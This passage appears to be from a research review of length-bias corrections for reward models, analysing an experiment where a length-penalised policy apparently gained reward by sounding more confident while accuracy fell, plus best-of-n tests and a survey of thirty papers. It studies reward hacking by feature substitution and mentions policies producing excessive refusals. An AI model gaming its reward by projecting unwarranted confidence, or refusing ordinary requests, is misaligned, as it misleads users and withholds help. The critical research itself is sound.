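Lamparth and colleagues favour the explanation that the penalty stopped the policy from gaining reward through longer responses, so it gained reward by sounding confident instead. Reward models tend to favour confidence, but the experiment didn't test whether the policy came to gain more reward from sounding confident.

A length penalty could also do harm directly by removing useful content. Bu and colleagues found that two methods of reducing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response. Stated confidence might then rise simply because the penalty removes hedges to save space. The experiment would count as harmful substitution under either explanation, because stated confidence rose and accuracy fell.

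The stable MMLU scores make a general loss of ability less likely. But an MMLU answer is a single letter, so learning to be brief has little chance to affect it. Answers in the TriviaQA test are also short, consisting of a guess and a probability. It isn't clear what useful content a shorter reply would lose there, or why a policy that sounded more confident would also guess worse.

Refusals or incomplete replies might explain part of the drop, but Lamparth and colleagues did not measure refusals. The reported averages give a small reason to check. At λ = 8, average confidence exceeded average accuracy by 0.43, but the calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.41. The calibration error can't normally be the smaller of the two if both are calculated from the same answers. Perhaps some replies lacked a stated confidence and counted only towards accuracy.

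One control would replace the reward model's score with a constant and adjust the length penalty until responses again averaged 170 tokens. If TriviaQA accuracy fell just as far, the reward model's preference for confidence could not be the reason. Another control would keep the reward model and the length penalty but remove the reward for confidence. Accuracy should then recover if the policy had been sacrificing it to sound confident, and stay low if brevity itself caused the drop. A third test would ask the trained policies for longer answers. If accuracy recovered, that would suggest the policies had retained the facts.

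Lamparth and colleagues suggest measuring how the reward model's score changes with stated confidence when length is fixed. They also propose trying weaker corrections whenever quality doesn't improve. If a weaker one raises quality, the full correction was too strong. If none does, they infer that the feature carried useful information. But in their own linear example, no partial correction helps even though the feature is purely spurious, because it happens to correlate with quality in the reference policy's responses.

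There is some evidence from other models. Miao and colleagues trained policies based on three language models, using a similar length penalty and a different reward model. The policies' win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusals. However, Miao and colleagues illustrated the refusals with examples and did not compare how often policies refused with and without the penalty. The GRPO experiment covers one policy model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and one language model judged all the TriviaQA answers.

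### Two published corrections, tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also used best-of-n selection to test two published length corrections: calibration by Huang and colleagues and projection by Fein and colleagues. They generated 64 responses to each AlpacaEval and GSM8K prompt with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, then selected the response that each of five reward models scored highest, with and without each correction.

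Across all AlpacaEval responses, calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n selection only compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The overall and within-prompt correlations can differ because some prompts call for longer answers than others. The table shows the within-prompt correlations for each reward model.

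| Reward model | No correction | Calibration | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 |

After calibration, three of the models that had favoured longer responses favoured shorter ones instead. On GSM8K, however, all five models favoured longer solutions after calibration.

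The effects on quality were mostly small. On AlpacaEval, the calibrated models' selections had length-adjusted win rates of 48.2% to 51.2% against the original selections (50% means no difference). Calibration lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 71.5% to 67.9%. Projection raised the AlpacaEval win rate above 50% for four models but lowered it to 46.2% for AllenAI-Llama-8B, even though projection nearly eliminated that model's correlation with length.

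A correlation over all prompts can also make a correction look worse than it is. In tests by Fein and colleagues, projection significantly raised the correlation over all prompts for one reward model, from 0.37 to 0.44, but it moved the correlation within AlpacaEval prompts closer to zero for all five models.

Lamparth and colleagues did not measure whether the selected responses became more confident or sycophantic, so these results don't show substitution. An auditor could also find the calibration problem by computing the correlation separately for each prompt, without optimising a policy. Lamparth and colleagues used the same calibration settings for every reward model, and tuning them for each one might have improved the results. The comparison with projection would benefit from independent replication, since Lamparth and Fein worked on both papers.

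### What thirty papers measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning and found none with enough evidence to show that a correction worked without side effects. For five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the best-of-n tests above. Another 12 measured policies and found that quality improved, but did not report changes across a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not measure how the policy's quality changed.

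This doesn't mean the corrections failed. The standard is demanding, and many of the papers appeared before anyone had proposed it. But none of the 30 measured how confident the resulting policies were, even though a length correction could easily affect that.

Correcting several features together leaves a policy fewer shortcuts to exploit, and tie training can also correct for features that nobody has identified. Developers would still need to examine the resulting policies, and a check limited to length, confidence and sycophancy could miss the excessive refusals that Miao and colleagues saw.
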